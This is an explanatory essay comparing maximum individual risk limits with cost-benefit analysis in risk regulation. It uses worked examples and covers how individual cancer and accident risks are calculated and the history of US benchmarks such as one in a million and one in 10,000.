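# Maximum individual risk limits and cost-benefit analysis

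## What an individual risk limit is and where it departs from cost-benefit analysis

An individual risk limit is a ceiling on the probability that an activity kills or seriously harms any one person. A regulator who applies such a limit does not let an activity push anyone's risk above the ceiling, however much it benefits everyone else. Agencies in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use figures of this kind, some much firmer than others, for air pollution, workplace hazards, nuclear power, chemical plants and floods. They usually combine them with cost-benefit analysis, which adds up an activity's good and bad effects across the whole population and compares the totals. The two methods often lead to the same decision. When they do not, the limit protects a few heavily exposed people but leaves others worse off, and sometimes some of those others die as a result.

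### Individual risk and population risk

Individual risk is the amount an activity adds to one particular person's probability of death or serious harm over a stated period. In *Why De Minimis?*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007) imagines a man whose chance of getting cancer is 0.01 without exposure to a toxin and 0.0101 with it. The toxin therefore adds a risk of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. A risk of one in a million every year for 70 years adds up to a lifetime risk of about 70 in a million, so a limit of one in a million is about 70 times stricter when it applies to a lifetime than when it applies to a single year.

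Population risk is the expected number of people the activity kills or harms, which is the sum of everyone's individual risk. In an earlier article, *Against "Individual Risk"* (2005), Adler compares a waste dump that affects 10,000 people, a workplace toxin that affects a million and a chemical in the drinking water of 100 million. If each hazard gives every exposed person a one-in-a-million risk of death, the dump causes 0.01 expected deaths, the workplace toxin 1 and the drinking water chemical 100. A regulator who looks only at individual risk will treat all three alike.

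Analysts call these statistical deaths. An expected toll of 0.01 means that a hundred similar dumps would together kill about one person, and nobody knows in advance whom. The expected toll is the same whether people die one at a time or all in one explosion, so regulators concerned about disasters separately measure the chance of many deaths in a single accident, which is called societal risk.

### Putting a price on risk

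Cost-benefit analysis puts a monetary value on expected deaths so that they can be weighed against electricity or the cost of a filter. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance* (2021) defines the value of a statistical life as the cost that people are willing to bear to reduce risks that could kill them. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and that each would pay $142 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department currently uses this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated 2026). British officials use the term "value of a prevented fatality", which the UK government describes as a value for small changes in fatality risk. Neither term refers to what a known person's life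 is worth, or to what someone would pay to escape certain death.

According to Adler's *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025), the White House budget office has routinely reported that the largest benefits of major federal regulations come from rules that reduce the risk of death.

### The two rules

Let r<sub>i</sub>(x) be the individual risk that option x puts on person i, and let D(x) be the population risk, the sum of r<sub>i</sub>(x) over everyone. Write v for the value of preventing a fatality, and B(x) and C(x) for the option's other benefits and costs. The net benefit of x is

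NB(x) = B(x) − C(x) − v × D(x)

and the two decision rules are:

| Rule | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Choose the x with the largest NB(x). |
| Individual risk limit L | Choose the x with the largest NB(x) among the options whose highest r<sub>i</sub>(x) is at most L. |

The second rule removes the options that exceed the risk limit, then applies the first rule to those that remain. A limit can therefore never lead to a larger net benefit than cost-benefit analysis does. The two net benefits are equal whenever the option with the largest net benefit already complies. Otherwise, the difference between them is the net benefit lost by imposing the limit.

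Individual risks enter NB(x) only through their sum, so cost-benefit analysis gives the same weight to a risk that falls on one person as to the same total risk spread over thousands. An agency could give concentrated risks more weight without setting a limit, by valuing them at more than v, but a large enough B(x) would still outweigh them. A limit rules out any option that exceeds it, however large B(x) is.

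The second rule also can't be used to choose between options when none of them complies. This hardly matters for a new factory, because the regulator can refuse permission and leave the added risk at zero, but it matters for a town below sea level, where the risk can't be avoided that way.

In practice, agencies don't strictly follow either rule. According to *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Posner and Sunstein, 2017), US agencies must list the costs and benefits of a regulation and generally show that the benefits justify the costs, which is a weaker requirement than choosing the best option available. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's official guidance on appraising policies and projects, tells officials to rank options by their discounted benefits minus discounted costs. It also tells them not to decide on the ranking alone, but to consider who gains and loses,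 and effects that can't be priced.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, calls the limit an "equity-based criterion" because it starts from the premise that all individuals have unconditional rights to certain levels of protection. Critics commonly object that such a criterion often leads regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, and so to alarm the public or buy safety at disproportionate cost. HSE calls cost-benefit reasoning a "utility-based criterion" and objects that it puts no upper bound on the risk to any individual. HSE therefore chose to use both, setting the limit at the top of the scale of risk and relying mainly on a comparison of costs and benefits below it.

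### A worked example

A regulator might have to choose between two ways of disposing of the same waste, with the same cost and benefits. Option X burns it at one site, where 100 neighbours breathe the fumes. Option Y disperses it thinly over a region of 10 million people. The regulator's limit on individual risk is 1 in 10,000 a year.

| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 100 | 10 million |
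| Annual risk to each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Value of those deaths at $14.2 million each | $1.42 million | $14.2 million |
| Within the limit? | No | Yes |

X comes out ahead in the cost-benefit analysis by $12.78 million a year. But the limit rules out X, because each neighbour's risk is ten times the maximum, and leaves Y, where the risk is a thousandth of the maximum. Choosing Y over X results in 0.9 more expected deaths a year.

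The limit changes how the risk is distributed. Over 40 years under X, each of the hundred neighbours has nearly a 4% chance of dying from the fumes, and about four of them do. Under Y, each resident's chance over the same period is 4 in a million, and about 40 people die.

In practice a regulator would first ask whether X can be made safer. HSE rules out an activity above its limit only if it can't be modified enough to bring the risk down, and even then allows for exceptional reasons. Suppose, then, that there is also an option Z, which is X with better filters that cut each neighbour's risk to 1 in 10,000 and the expected deaths to 0.01 a year. Compared with X, the filters prevent 0.09 expected deaths a year, worth about $1.28 million, so they pass a cost-benefit test if they cost less than that. But if the limit rules out X, the only alternative to Z is Y, and Z is better than Y as long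 as the filters cost less than about $14.06 million a year. If the filters cost between $1.28 million and $14.06 million a year, the limit therefore leads the regulator to require them even though they fail the cost-benefit test against X. At the top of that range, the spending comes to some $156 million for each expected death prevented, compared with X. A limit may therefore lead to extra spending when an activity can be made safer, or to extra deaths when it can't.

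Sven Ove Hansson gives a starker version of the choice in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). He compares exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so anyone who only minimises expected deaths must choose to expose the one person. Hansson thinks it morally reasonable to refuse, out of fairness to that person. But a limit is easier to defend here than in the case of X and Y, because fairness adds only 0.1 expected deaths and saves someone from almost certain death. In the waste example, fairness multiplies the expected deaths by ten, and the people it protects faced a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year.

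### Upper limits and negligible levels

An upper limit is the level above which a regulator forbids a risk. Many regulators also have a lower benchmark, below which they ignore a risk or stop looking for ways to reduce it. Travis and colleagues (1987) studied 132 American decisions about cancer risks. They called a risk *de manifestis* if it was so high that agencies almost always acted on it, and *de minimis* if it was so low that agencies almost never did. Agencies regulated some of the risks in between and left others alone.

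The phrase "one in a million" causes confusion because some regulators use it as a lower benchmark and others as a ceiling, and Adler gives American examples of each. Under Superfund, the programme for cleaning up abandoned toxic waste sites, the Environmental Protection Agency uses it as a lower benchmark, requiring no clean-up if a highly exposed person's added lifetime cancer risk is below one in a million. The Food and Drug Administration uses it as a ceiling when it licenses cancer-causing food additives that fall outside a statutory ban, making sure that a heavy consumer's lifetime risk is no greater than one in a million. In the Clean Air Act it is neither, since a risk above one in a million obliges the Environmental Protection Agency to consider stricter standards but does not by itself prohibit anything. HSE also uses one in a million as a lower benchmark, but per year, which over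 a lifetime is about 70 times looser than the Superfund figure.

An upper limit can forbid an activity that would kill few people, as it does with X, and a lower benchmark can lead a regulator to ignore one that kills many. In a country of 60 million, a risk of one in a million a year to everybody means 60 expected deaths a year. If the regulator in the waste example added a lower benchmark at that level, Y would fall well below it, and the regulator would reject X over 0.1 expected deaths while ignoring Y's one expected death.

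### Constraint, rule of thumb or mistake

A rule that forbids something "whatever the benefits" sounds like a moral rule. Moral views are called deontological if they hold that some acts are wrong even when they bring about the best total outcome. *Deontological Ethics* (Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) discusses the usual example, a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Someone who judges acts only by their results has to favour the killing if it has no further consequences. A deontologist holds that the surgeon may not do it, and many would add that he may not do it even to prevent several other surgeons from doing the same. Philosophers call such a prohibition a side constraint because it restricts what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal and is not itself weighed. The limit L has the same form in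 the second rule, where it is not part of NB(x).

A risk limit written as a constraint need not be absolute. Moderate deontologists accept that a constraint gives way when enough is at stake, and Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), argue that economists can include such constraints in cost-benefit analysis. For a risk limit, that could mean allowing a breach only when the net benefit of the best forbidden option exceeds that of the best permitted one by more than some amount T. The limit has no effect if T is zero and is absolute if T is infinite.

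Cost-benefit analysis might also be able to account for the moral concern without an individual risk limit. Posner and Sunstein argue that people suffer a real loss of welfare when regulation neglects their moral values, and that agencies are wrong to ignore that loss. If the 10 million people in the waste example would each pay more than about $1.28 a year to avoid imposing the danger on 100 neighbours, that alone would outweigh X's advantage, and cost-benefit analysis would favour Y. This would put a price on the concern for the neighbours, but a deontologist denies that it has one.

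Adler concluded in 2007 that none of the main moral theories, as applied by a perfectly rational and conscientious official, supports low-probability thresholds, whether as ceilings or as cut-offs. He thought that if they can be defended at all, it is mainly as shortcuts for officials with limited time and information.

An individual risk limit could be a moral constraint, a rough rule of thumb or a mistake. If it is a constraint, the regulator was right to forbid X, despite the terrible consequence of nine extra deaths in a decade. If it is a rule of thumb, the regulator should set it aside in this case, where the calculation is easy and favors allowing X. If it is a mistake, the ban causes those nine deaths for no good reason.

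## How the risk to one person is defined and calculated

Nobody can measure a cancer risk of one in a million, because the few cases it causes can't be distinguished from other cancers. Regulators therefore calculate individual risk with a model, in which they have to assume where a person is, how long they stay there, and what habits they have. Changing these assumptions can change the calculated risk tenfold, even if the hazard stays the same.

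### From emissions to a lifetime cancer risk

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes how it calculates the risk from air pollution in its *Residual Risk Report to Congress* (1999). Analysts first assess whether a pollutant can cause cancer. They then estimate how much of it a plant emits, model how it spreads, and work out what concentration people breathe. Finally, they combine that concentration with an estimate of the pollutant's potency.

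EPA's main figure for a single person is the maximum individual risk (MIR), the estimated lifetime cancer risk to someone exposed to the highest modelled concentration. The calculation assumes that this person breathes air at that concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years. The potency figure, or unit risk, is the added lifetime risk of cancer from breathing one microgram of the pollutant per cubic metre of air (1 µg/m³) continuously. The last step is then a multiplication:

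lifetime risk = concentration × unit risk

For benzene, a component of petrol that causes leukaemia, EPA's *Benzene; CASRN 71-43-2* (1988, cancer section last revised in 2000) gives a unit risk of 2.2 to 7.8 in a million per µg/m³. Dividing one in a million by each of these figures gives the concentration that produces a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, 0.13 to 0.45 µg/m³. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the concentrations are a hundred times higher, 13 to 45 µg/m³.

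Suppose a refinery raises the benzene concentration at the nearest house by 2 µg/m³. The MIR is then between 4.4 and 15.6 in a million. But a resident might spend 16 hours a day at home and move away after ten years. If she breathes clean air the rest of the time, her exposure is less than a tenth of the exposure assumed in the MIR, and her risk is between 0.4 and 1.5 in a million.

### Where the potency figure comes from

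EPA derived the benzene figure from a study of 1,165 men who had worked in a rubber factory. By the end of 1981, nine of them had died of leukaemia, compared with an expected 2.7. The researchers measured exposure in ppm-years; one ppm-year is a year of work in air containing one part per million of benzene. Among men with at least 200 ppm-years, there were five deaths, compared with an expected 0.21. Among those with fewer than 40, there were two, close to the expected 1.83.

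Someone who breathes 0.13 µg/m³ of benzene for 70 years accumulates a dose of about 0.003 ppm-years. To estimate the risk at such doses, EPA assumes that risk is proportional to dose. The study of rubber workers is too small to detect an effect at low doses, so it can't confirm or refute this assumption. EPA calls the assumption a default that protects public health, and accepts that the true risk could be higher or lower. Some data from Chinese factories suggested that benzene might do more harm per unit at low doses than at high ones.

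The range from 2.2 to 7.8 arises because nobody measured the benzene in the factory's air before 1946, and two research teams later estimated the men's exposure differently. The more benzene the men breathed, the less potent it must have been to cause the same nine deaths. An analyst named Crump calculated 96 unit risks from different combinations of exposure estimates, diseases and dose-response models, and the highest was about 290 times the lowest. EPA's range is much narrower mainly because the agency kept only the straight-line models.

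Even within the narrow range, the choice of value can determine whether a plant complies with a limit. If the highest concentration around a plant is 30 µg/m³, the MIR is 66 in a million at the low end of the range and 234 in a million at the high end. A limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, falls between the two. EPA considers every value in the range equally plausible, so it can't determine from the science whether this plant exceeds the limit.

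### How cautious the estimates are

Agencies usually choose assumptions that are more likely to overstate a risk than understate it, such as 70 years of continuous exposure. EPA also defines a unit risk as an upper bound, but both ends of the range for benzene are best estimates.

Combining several cautious assumptions can make a risk estimate far more cautious than any one of them would. For example, a risk might be the product of three independent and equally uncertain quantities, each with a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale. If an analyst picks a value for each that has a 5% chance of being too low, the product has only about a 0.2% chance of being too low.

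Critics in Congress have complained that this exaggerates risks. The director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, disputed the charge in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*. One reason to doubt it is that the cautious assumptions mostly concern exposure, while people also differ in how susceptible they are. The benzene figure comes from adult men fit enough to work in a factory, and a child or someone already ill might be more sensitive. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, distinguish this variability between people from uncertainty about a value. More data might reduce the uncertainty but not the variability.

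A high estimate is useful for screening, because a plant that passes under pessimistic assumptions needs no further study. EPA starts with simple models and uses more refined ones where the results warrant them. But a high estimate is unsuitable for cost-benefit analysis, which requires the expected number of deaths. Multiplying the MIR by the number of neighbours would overstate the deaths, since almost all neighbours breathe less of the pollutant than the person for whom the MIR is calculated. A limit and a cost-benefit analysis may therefore lead to different conclusions about a plant partly because they differ on the size of the risk, with the limit using a pessimistic estimate and the analysis an average one.

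### The risk from an accident

Accident hazards need a different calculation because most of the time there is no exposure. Analysts list the possible accidents and estimate how often each would occur. They multiply each frequency by the chance that the accident would kill a person at a given location, and add up the results.

A plant that stores chlorine might have two such accidents, a ruptured tank and a leaking pipe. For a person standing at a particular spot outside the fence, the calculation could look like this:

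| | Tank ruptures | Pipe leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the wind carries the gas to this spot | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that the gas kills a person there | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |
| Annual risk of death | 0.5 in a million | 0.5 in a million |

The total risk is one in a million a year. The rare disaster and the more frequent leak contribute equally to it, though they differ greatly in how many people they might kill at once. Analysts can repeat the calculation for other spots and draw contours on a map through those with the same risk. Adler quotes a textbook that lists such contours among the common measures of individual risk.

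The frequencies are uncertain too. A tank expected to rupture once in 100,000 years will almost certainly not rupture during the plant's life, so analysts have to rely on the record of similar tanks elsewhere or on estimates of how often the parts fail.

### Which individual

American, British and Dutch regulators apply these calculations to different people:

| Individual | What the regulator assumes | Example |
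|---|---|---|
| Most exposed person | Breathes the highest modelled concentration for a lifetime | American air pollution rules |
| Average person | Bears the mean risk of everyone in a defined area | American safety goal for nuclear reactors |
| Hypothetical person | Has stated habits, such as a certain number of hours at work or at home | British practice |
| Notional person | Stays at one spot all year without protection | Dutch rules for hazardous plants |

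A limit based on the average person gives the least protection to those in most danger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average individual near a plant, should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. According to Adler, that is 1 in 2 million a year. Suppose that 100 people beside a plant each face an annual risk of 10 in a million, and that 9,900 people further away each face 0.1 in a million. The average is about 0.2 in a million, well within the goal, even though the 100 people beside the plant each face 20 times the goal's level. Counting people even further away would lower the average without making anyone safer.

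The highly exposed person whose risk an agency limits is not always the most exposed. The Food and Drug Administration's heavy consumer is at the 90th percentile, so a tenth of consumers eat more of the additive. OSHA considers a worker exposed for an entire working life, though few workers are exposed that long.

In Britain, HSE calculates the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard, and it can define several such people to cover different ways of being exposed to the same hazard. This is more realistic than assuming constant exposure, but the result depends on the habits that HSE assumes. The Dutch calculation does assume constant exposure, so its figure describes how dangerous a place is and is the same for a school as for an empty field. The figure is useful for deciding where to allow houses because it doesn't depend on who lives there now.

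At the spot outside the chlorine plant, the notional person's risk is one in a million a year. A hypothetical resident who is at home three quarters of the time, stays indoors while there, and is a fifth as likely to die indoors as in the open has a risk of 0.15 in a million. A limit of 0.5 in a million would forbid the plant if it applied to the notional person but permit it if it applied to the resident. Limits from two countries are therefore hard to compare without knowing which individual each one applies to.

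### Annual and lifetime figures

The periods also have to match. If r is the annual risk and it stays the same, the risk over 70 years is

1 − (1 − r)<sup>70</sup>

which is almost exactly 70 × r when r is small. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 is therefore about 1.4 in a million a year.

EPA's upper benchmark for cancer risk from air pollution is 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime, and the Dutch limit for homes near hazardous plants is 1 in a million a year. Over a 70-year lifetime, the EPA benchmark is only about 1.4 times as high as the Dutch limit. But the EPA benchmark applies to cases of cancer, while the Dutch limit applies to deaths. If 70% of the cancers were fatal, the two would permit the same lifetime risk of death, and if fewer were fatal, the EPA benchmark would be stricter. Even when the risk of death is the same, the years of life lost can differ, because cancer deaths tend to come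 late in life, whereas an explosion can kill someone at any age.

An annual limit also restricts how much of the risk can fall in any one year. If an installation operates for only one year and gives its neighbours a risk of 5 in a million, that risk is five times the Dutch annual figure but only a twentieth of the American lifetime figure.

### A frequency for a type of person

All of these calculations estimate the risk to a kind of person. Adler argues that they also use the wrong kind of probability for many of the purposes they serve. A frequentist probability is how often something happens in a class of cases, such as the share of people with a certain exposure who get cancer. An epistemic or Bayesian probability is how strongly someone believes that something will happen, given what they know. Adler finds that agencies' numerical tests of individual risk use frequentist probabilities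 and identify the individual by exposure, not by name.

"The most exposed person" may not refer to anyone in particular. Suppose there is a 60% chance that this person will be a woman with an added risk of 3 in a million, and a 40% chance that it will be a man with an added risk of 1 in a million. On Adler's analysis, the figure for the most exposed person is best seen as the average of the two risks weighted by their probabilities, which here is 2.2 in a million, a risk that neither of them has.

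An official who wants to bring about the best expected outcome has to weigh each possible outcome by how likely she thinks it is. For benzene, she would assign a probability to each model of how dose affects risk and average over them. If she thought every value from 2.2 to 7.8 in a million equally likely, her estimate of the unit risk would be 5 in a million. If she also gave a 50% probability to a model on which low doses do no harm, her estimate would fall to 2.5 in a million. Adler reports that American agencies have generally resisted this approach. In his later book, he treats a policy as an array of risk profiles, one for each individual, and assesses the whole array instead of comparing one person's risk with a threshold.

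Adler also separates two meanings of "the risk from a source". It can mean the increase in a person's probability of dying or the probability that the source causes the death. An airbag, for example, occasionally kills a passenger but saves many more, so it lowers a typical passenger's probability of dying while still having some probability of killing her. Agencies normally use the increase. Adler suggests that the causal meaning may suit certain moral theories better, and someone who sees a limit as a constraint on killing might well prefer it.

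### The group behind the number

Replacing frequencies with degrees of belief doesn't produce a single true risk for each person. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. A statistician could find people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, and count how many die within a year. If she also matched on something else, she would get a different group and probably a different answer. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

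Dawid sees little evidence that the answer would settle on one value as she added more facts about Sam. This would also be hard to check, because each added fact shrinks the group of people who match Sam, until only Sam is left. With enough detail, even a coin toss might become predictable, and the probability of heads would then be 0 or 1.

The problem remains even with plenty of data. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be his failure rate in other exams, other students' failure rate in statistics, or his own failure rate if he took the statistics exam repeatedly. All three figures are reasonable, and they will usually differ.

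Dawid also tries the opposite approach, which starts from forecasts for individuals and tests them against what happens. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. He shows that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test that this information allows, their forecasts must converge in the long run. But the forecasts they converge on depend on the information they use, and the result doesn't fix the probability for any single case. Among the cases to which a less-informed forecaster gave 40%, a better-informed forecaster's figures vary from case to case and average 40%.

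The same applies to people under a risk limit. Suppose everyone near a plant has a calculated cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, exactly the limit, and scientists then find that a tenth of them are five times as sensitive as the rest. If the average risk stays the same, the sensitive people have a risk of about 3.6 in 10,000 and the others about 0.7 in 10,000. The plant, which had complied with the limit, now exceeds it for one neighbour in ten. If scientists knew exactly who would get cancer from the plant, each person's risk would be 0 or 1, and any limit below 1 would forbid the plant if it was going to give even one person cancer.

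So a limit can guarantee that nobody's exposure exceeds the level at which a person of the specified type would have a risk of L. It can't guarantee that nobody's probability of harm exceeds L unless the regulator also says what information that probability depends on. The exposure guarantee still helps the neighbours, because inspectors can measure concentrations and the plant can't justify a higher exposure for one household by pointing to benefits for others. But it protects people equally only if they are equally susceptible.

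Dawid would still use individual risk. For decisions such as whether to release a prisoner on parole, he suggests using only a few characteristics, which a statute could specify, and testing the forecasts against outcomes. The resulting figures are less precise about each person but more likely to be reliable. Pollution regulators already use few characteristics, but they can rarely test their forecasts against outcomes. For example, if a million people each had a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of leukaemia from benzene, there would be about one extra case among the thousands that would occur anyway.

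Dawid accepts that someone might appeal because the chosen characteristics left out an important fact about his case. A parole board can respond by reassessing one prisoner, but a regulator who accepts such an appeal from one of the sensitive neighbours has to change the air that everyone breathes. The plant would have to cut its emissions by 72% to bring that neighbour's risk down to 1 in 10,000.

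## American cancer-risk benchmarks, from one in a million to one in ten thousand

The two best-known American benchmarks for cancer risk are one in a million and one in 10,000. The first comes from a rule about drug residues in meat. The second became EPA's benchmark for air pollution in 1989, after a court ordered the agency to decide what risk was acceptable before it considered costs. Neither began as a judgement about how much risk a factory's neighbours should have to bear.

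### From 1 in 100 million to one in a million

An experiment on 100 animals can't show that a dose carries a cancer risk below one in a hundred, let alone one in a million. In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute therefore proposed treating a risk of 1 in 100 million as "virtual safety" and extrapolating from the experiment to the dose that would carry that risk.

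If none of the 100 animals develops a tumour, the true tumour rate could still be as high as 4.5% at 99% confidence. Mantel and Bryan started from that upper bound. They assumed that the risk follows a bell curve, moving one standard deviation further into the tail for every tenfold cut in the dose. A rate of 4.5% is 1.7 standard deviations from the middle of the curve, and a rate of 1 in 100 million is 5.6 away. The dose therefore has to fall tenfold 3.9 times, to about 1/8,000 of the experimental dose.

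In 1958 Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, but in 1962 it let farmers give livestock cancer-causing drugs, such as the synthetic hormone DES, if an approved test found no residue in the meat. Whether a test finds residue depends on its sensitivity, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how sensitive the tests must be. In 1973 it proposed requiring tests that could detect any residue with a lifetime cancer risk above one in 100 million. Its final rule in 1977 relaxed the figure to one in a million because FDA thought the stricter one would restrict the drugs without much benefit to public health.

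Raising the permitted risk a hundredfold, from 1 in 100 million to one in a million, raises the permitted dose only about sevenfold under Mantel and Bryan's bell curve. In 1979 FDA proposed replacing the curve with a straight line, like the one EPA uses for benzene. With a straight line, reducing a risk of 4.5% to one in a million requires cutting the dose to 1/45,000. In this example, a limit of one in a million with the straight line is more than five times as strict as a limit of 1 in 100 million with the bell curve.

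### Significant risk at work

In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplaces from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Writing for four of the nine justices, John Paul Stevens held that OSHA first had to show that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Stevens left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

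OSHA took a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working life as its guide to which risks were significant enough to regulate, but workers may lawfully face more. When it reissued the benzene rule in 1987, it estimated that 45 years of exposure at the old limit would cause 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and 45 years at the new limit about 10, still ten times the level it considered significant. OSHA went no lower because it did not think a stricter standard was feasible. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1981, in a case about cotton dust, that the agency must reduce significant risks as far as feasible and not weigh the costs against the benefits.

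### Cost barred from the first step

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required EPA to control hazardous pollutants to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". If every dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, only zero emissions would seem to meet that standard, and zero emissions would have closed whole industries. EPA avoided requiring zero emissions by weighing costs and feasibility along with health. On that basis it withdrew a proposal for stricter vinyl chloride standards, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

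In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that EPA had acted improperly. The case is usually called *Vinyl Chloride*. EPA explains the ruling in the benzene rule that followed it, EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989). The court required two steps:

1. EPA decides what level of risk is "safe" or "acceptable", considering only health. Safe does not mean free of risk, since few people think driving a car or breathing city air unsafe.
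2. EPA sets the standard at that level or below it, to provide an ample margin of safety. Here it may consider cost, technical feasibility and other relevant factors, but it can't go back above the level from the first step.

This has the structure of an individual risk limit combined with cost-benefit analysis. The court did not say how much risk was acceptable, or even require EPA to measure it person by person.

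EPA complained that the ruling, by separating the steps, made it ignore the benefits of an activity and the feasibility of controls, things "that EPA (or anyone) would normally consider" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. But if EPA could weigh benefits in the first step, that step would no longer set a limit.

### The 1989 benzene rule

EPA had proposed four ways of carrying out the first step:

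| Approach | When a risk is acceptable |
|---|---|
| A | Case by case, after considering all the health information |
| B | The sources cause no more than 1 cancer case a year in total |
| C | The MIR is no higher than 1 in 10,000 |
| D | The MIR is no higher than one in a million |

Most commenters favoured A or D. EPA chose a mixture. In the first step, it generally presumes that a maximum individual risk (MIR) of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, then considers the number of cancer cases, how the risk is spread over the population, the strength of the evidence that the pollutant causes cancer, and the uncertainties. In the second step, it tries to bring as many people as possible to a lifetime risk of one in a million or less.

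EPA wrote that the 1 in 10,000 benchmark "does not constitute a rigid line", partly because the MIR is a cautious estimate and not necessarily the true risk. EPA might accept an MIR above the benchmark, or reject one below it if, for example, a great many people were exposed. To support the figure, it cited a survey of risks that Americans already faced, but these ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million over a lifetime, which is too wide a range to single out any one figure. EPA also noted that 1 in 10,000 was in line with many of its earlier decisions.

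The rule covered several kinds of plant that released benzene. For the four that still did so, EPA's estimates were:

| Source | MIR per 10,000 before the decision | MIR per 10,000 after it | Cancer cases a year before | Cancer cases a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants recovering by-products from coke-making | 70 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Storage vessels | 0.4 to 4 | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.04 |
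| Ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Leaking equipment | 6 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Two of the four sources stayed above the benchmark. EPA defended accepting this by arguing that its risk estimates were too high. It thought equipment leaked much less than it had estimated, and that coke plants would not run at full capacity for 70 years. It also noted that only about 100 people near the coke plants would face a risk of 1 in 10,000 or more, with one cancer among them every 5,000 years.

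The argument about overestimation is compatible with a limit on individual risk, since it concerns how large the risk really is. The argument about the number of people at risk conflicts with such a limit, because a person facing a risk of 2 in 10,000 is no safer when only 99 others face a similar one. By counting cases in the first step, EPA reintroduced some of the reasoning of cost-benefit analysis, but without considering costs.

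Of the other approaches, D would have rejected all four sources, including the ethylbenzene and styrene plants, which EPA expected to cause one cancer every 330 years. Approach B would have accepted everything except the uncontrolled coke plants. A rigid version of approach C would have rejected the coke plants even with controls. The stricter controls that EPA considered would still have left the MIR at 2 in 10,000, so EPA would have had to find some other technology or close plants.

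In the second step, EPA did something close to cost-benefit analysis without stating a price for a cancer case. Dividing its annual costs by the cases avoided each year gives the following figures, in early-1980s dollars:

| Control | Annual cost | Cases avoided a year | Cost per case | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better seals and fittings on storage vessels | $0.1 million | 0.01 to 0.06 | $1.7 million to $10 million | Required |
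| Additional seals on storage vessels | $1.2 million | 0.01 | $120 million | Rejected |
| More controls at ethylbenzene and styrene plants | $0.2 million | 0.002 | $100 million | Rejected |
| More controls at coke plants | $6 million | 0.02 | $300 million | Rejected |

EPA said the costs of the measures it rejected were disproportionate to the small reductions in risk. It estimated that more than 99% of the people living within 50 km of the sources would have a risk of no more than about one in a million. Most of them already had a risk that low because they lived far enough away.

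### One in a million in the 1990 Act

In 1990, Congress rewrote this part of the Clean Air Act to require EPA first to set standards based on the emission control that the better plants already achieve, and then, within eight years, to review the remaining risk. Section 112(f) requires EPA to issue further standards if plants in a category emit a carcinogen and the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk is one in a million or higher. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2024) states that Congress also expressly preserved the 1989 approach.

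In 2008 the Natural Resources Defense Council challenged EPA's decision to leave the standards for synthetic organic chemical plants unchanged, with an MIR of up to 100 in a million. It argued that the standards had to bring the most exposed person's risk below one in a million. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It held that the one-in-a-million figure determines when EPA must act, and that Congress had adopted the 1989 benzene approach, which tolerates a risk of 100 in a million, for deciding how far EPA must reduce the risk.

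EPA uses the same two figures for Superfund, but as the ends of a range. Its 1990 regulation treats a lifetime cancer risk between one in a million and 1 in 10,000 as acceptable after a clean-up. Officials start with one in a million as the goal and can accept a higher risk within the range because of technical difficulty, uncertainty or cost. The cost per cancer avoided can be very high where few people are exposed. Guidance from 1991 adds that a site with a risk below 1 in 10,000 generally doesn't need a clean-up. A site with a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 may therefore get no clean-up, while one with a risk of 2 in 10,000 may get a clean-up that aims for one in a million.

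### What agencies did in practice

Travis and colleagues' review of 132 federal decisions shows how agencies had behaved before the benzene rule. The levels at which they always or never acted depended on how many people were exposed:

| | Small exposed population | Entire US population |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

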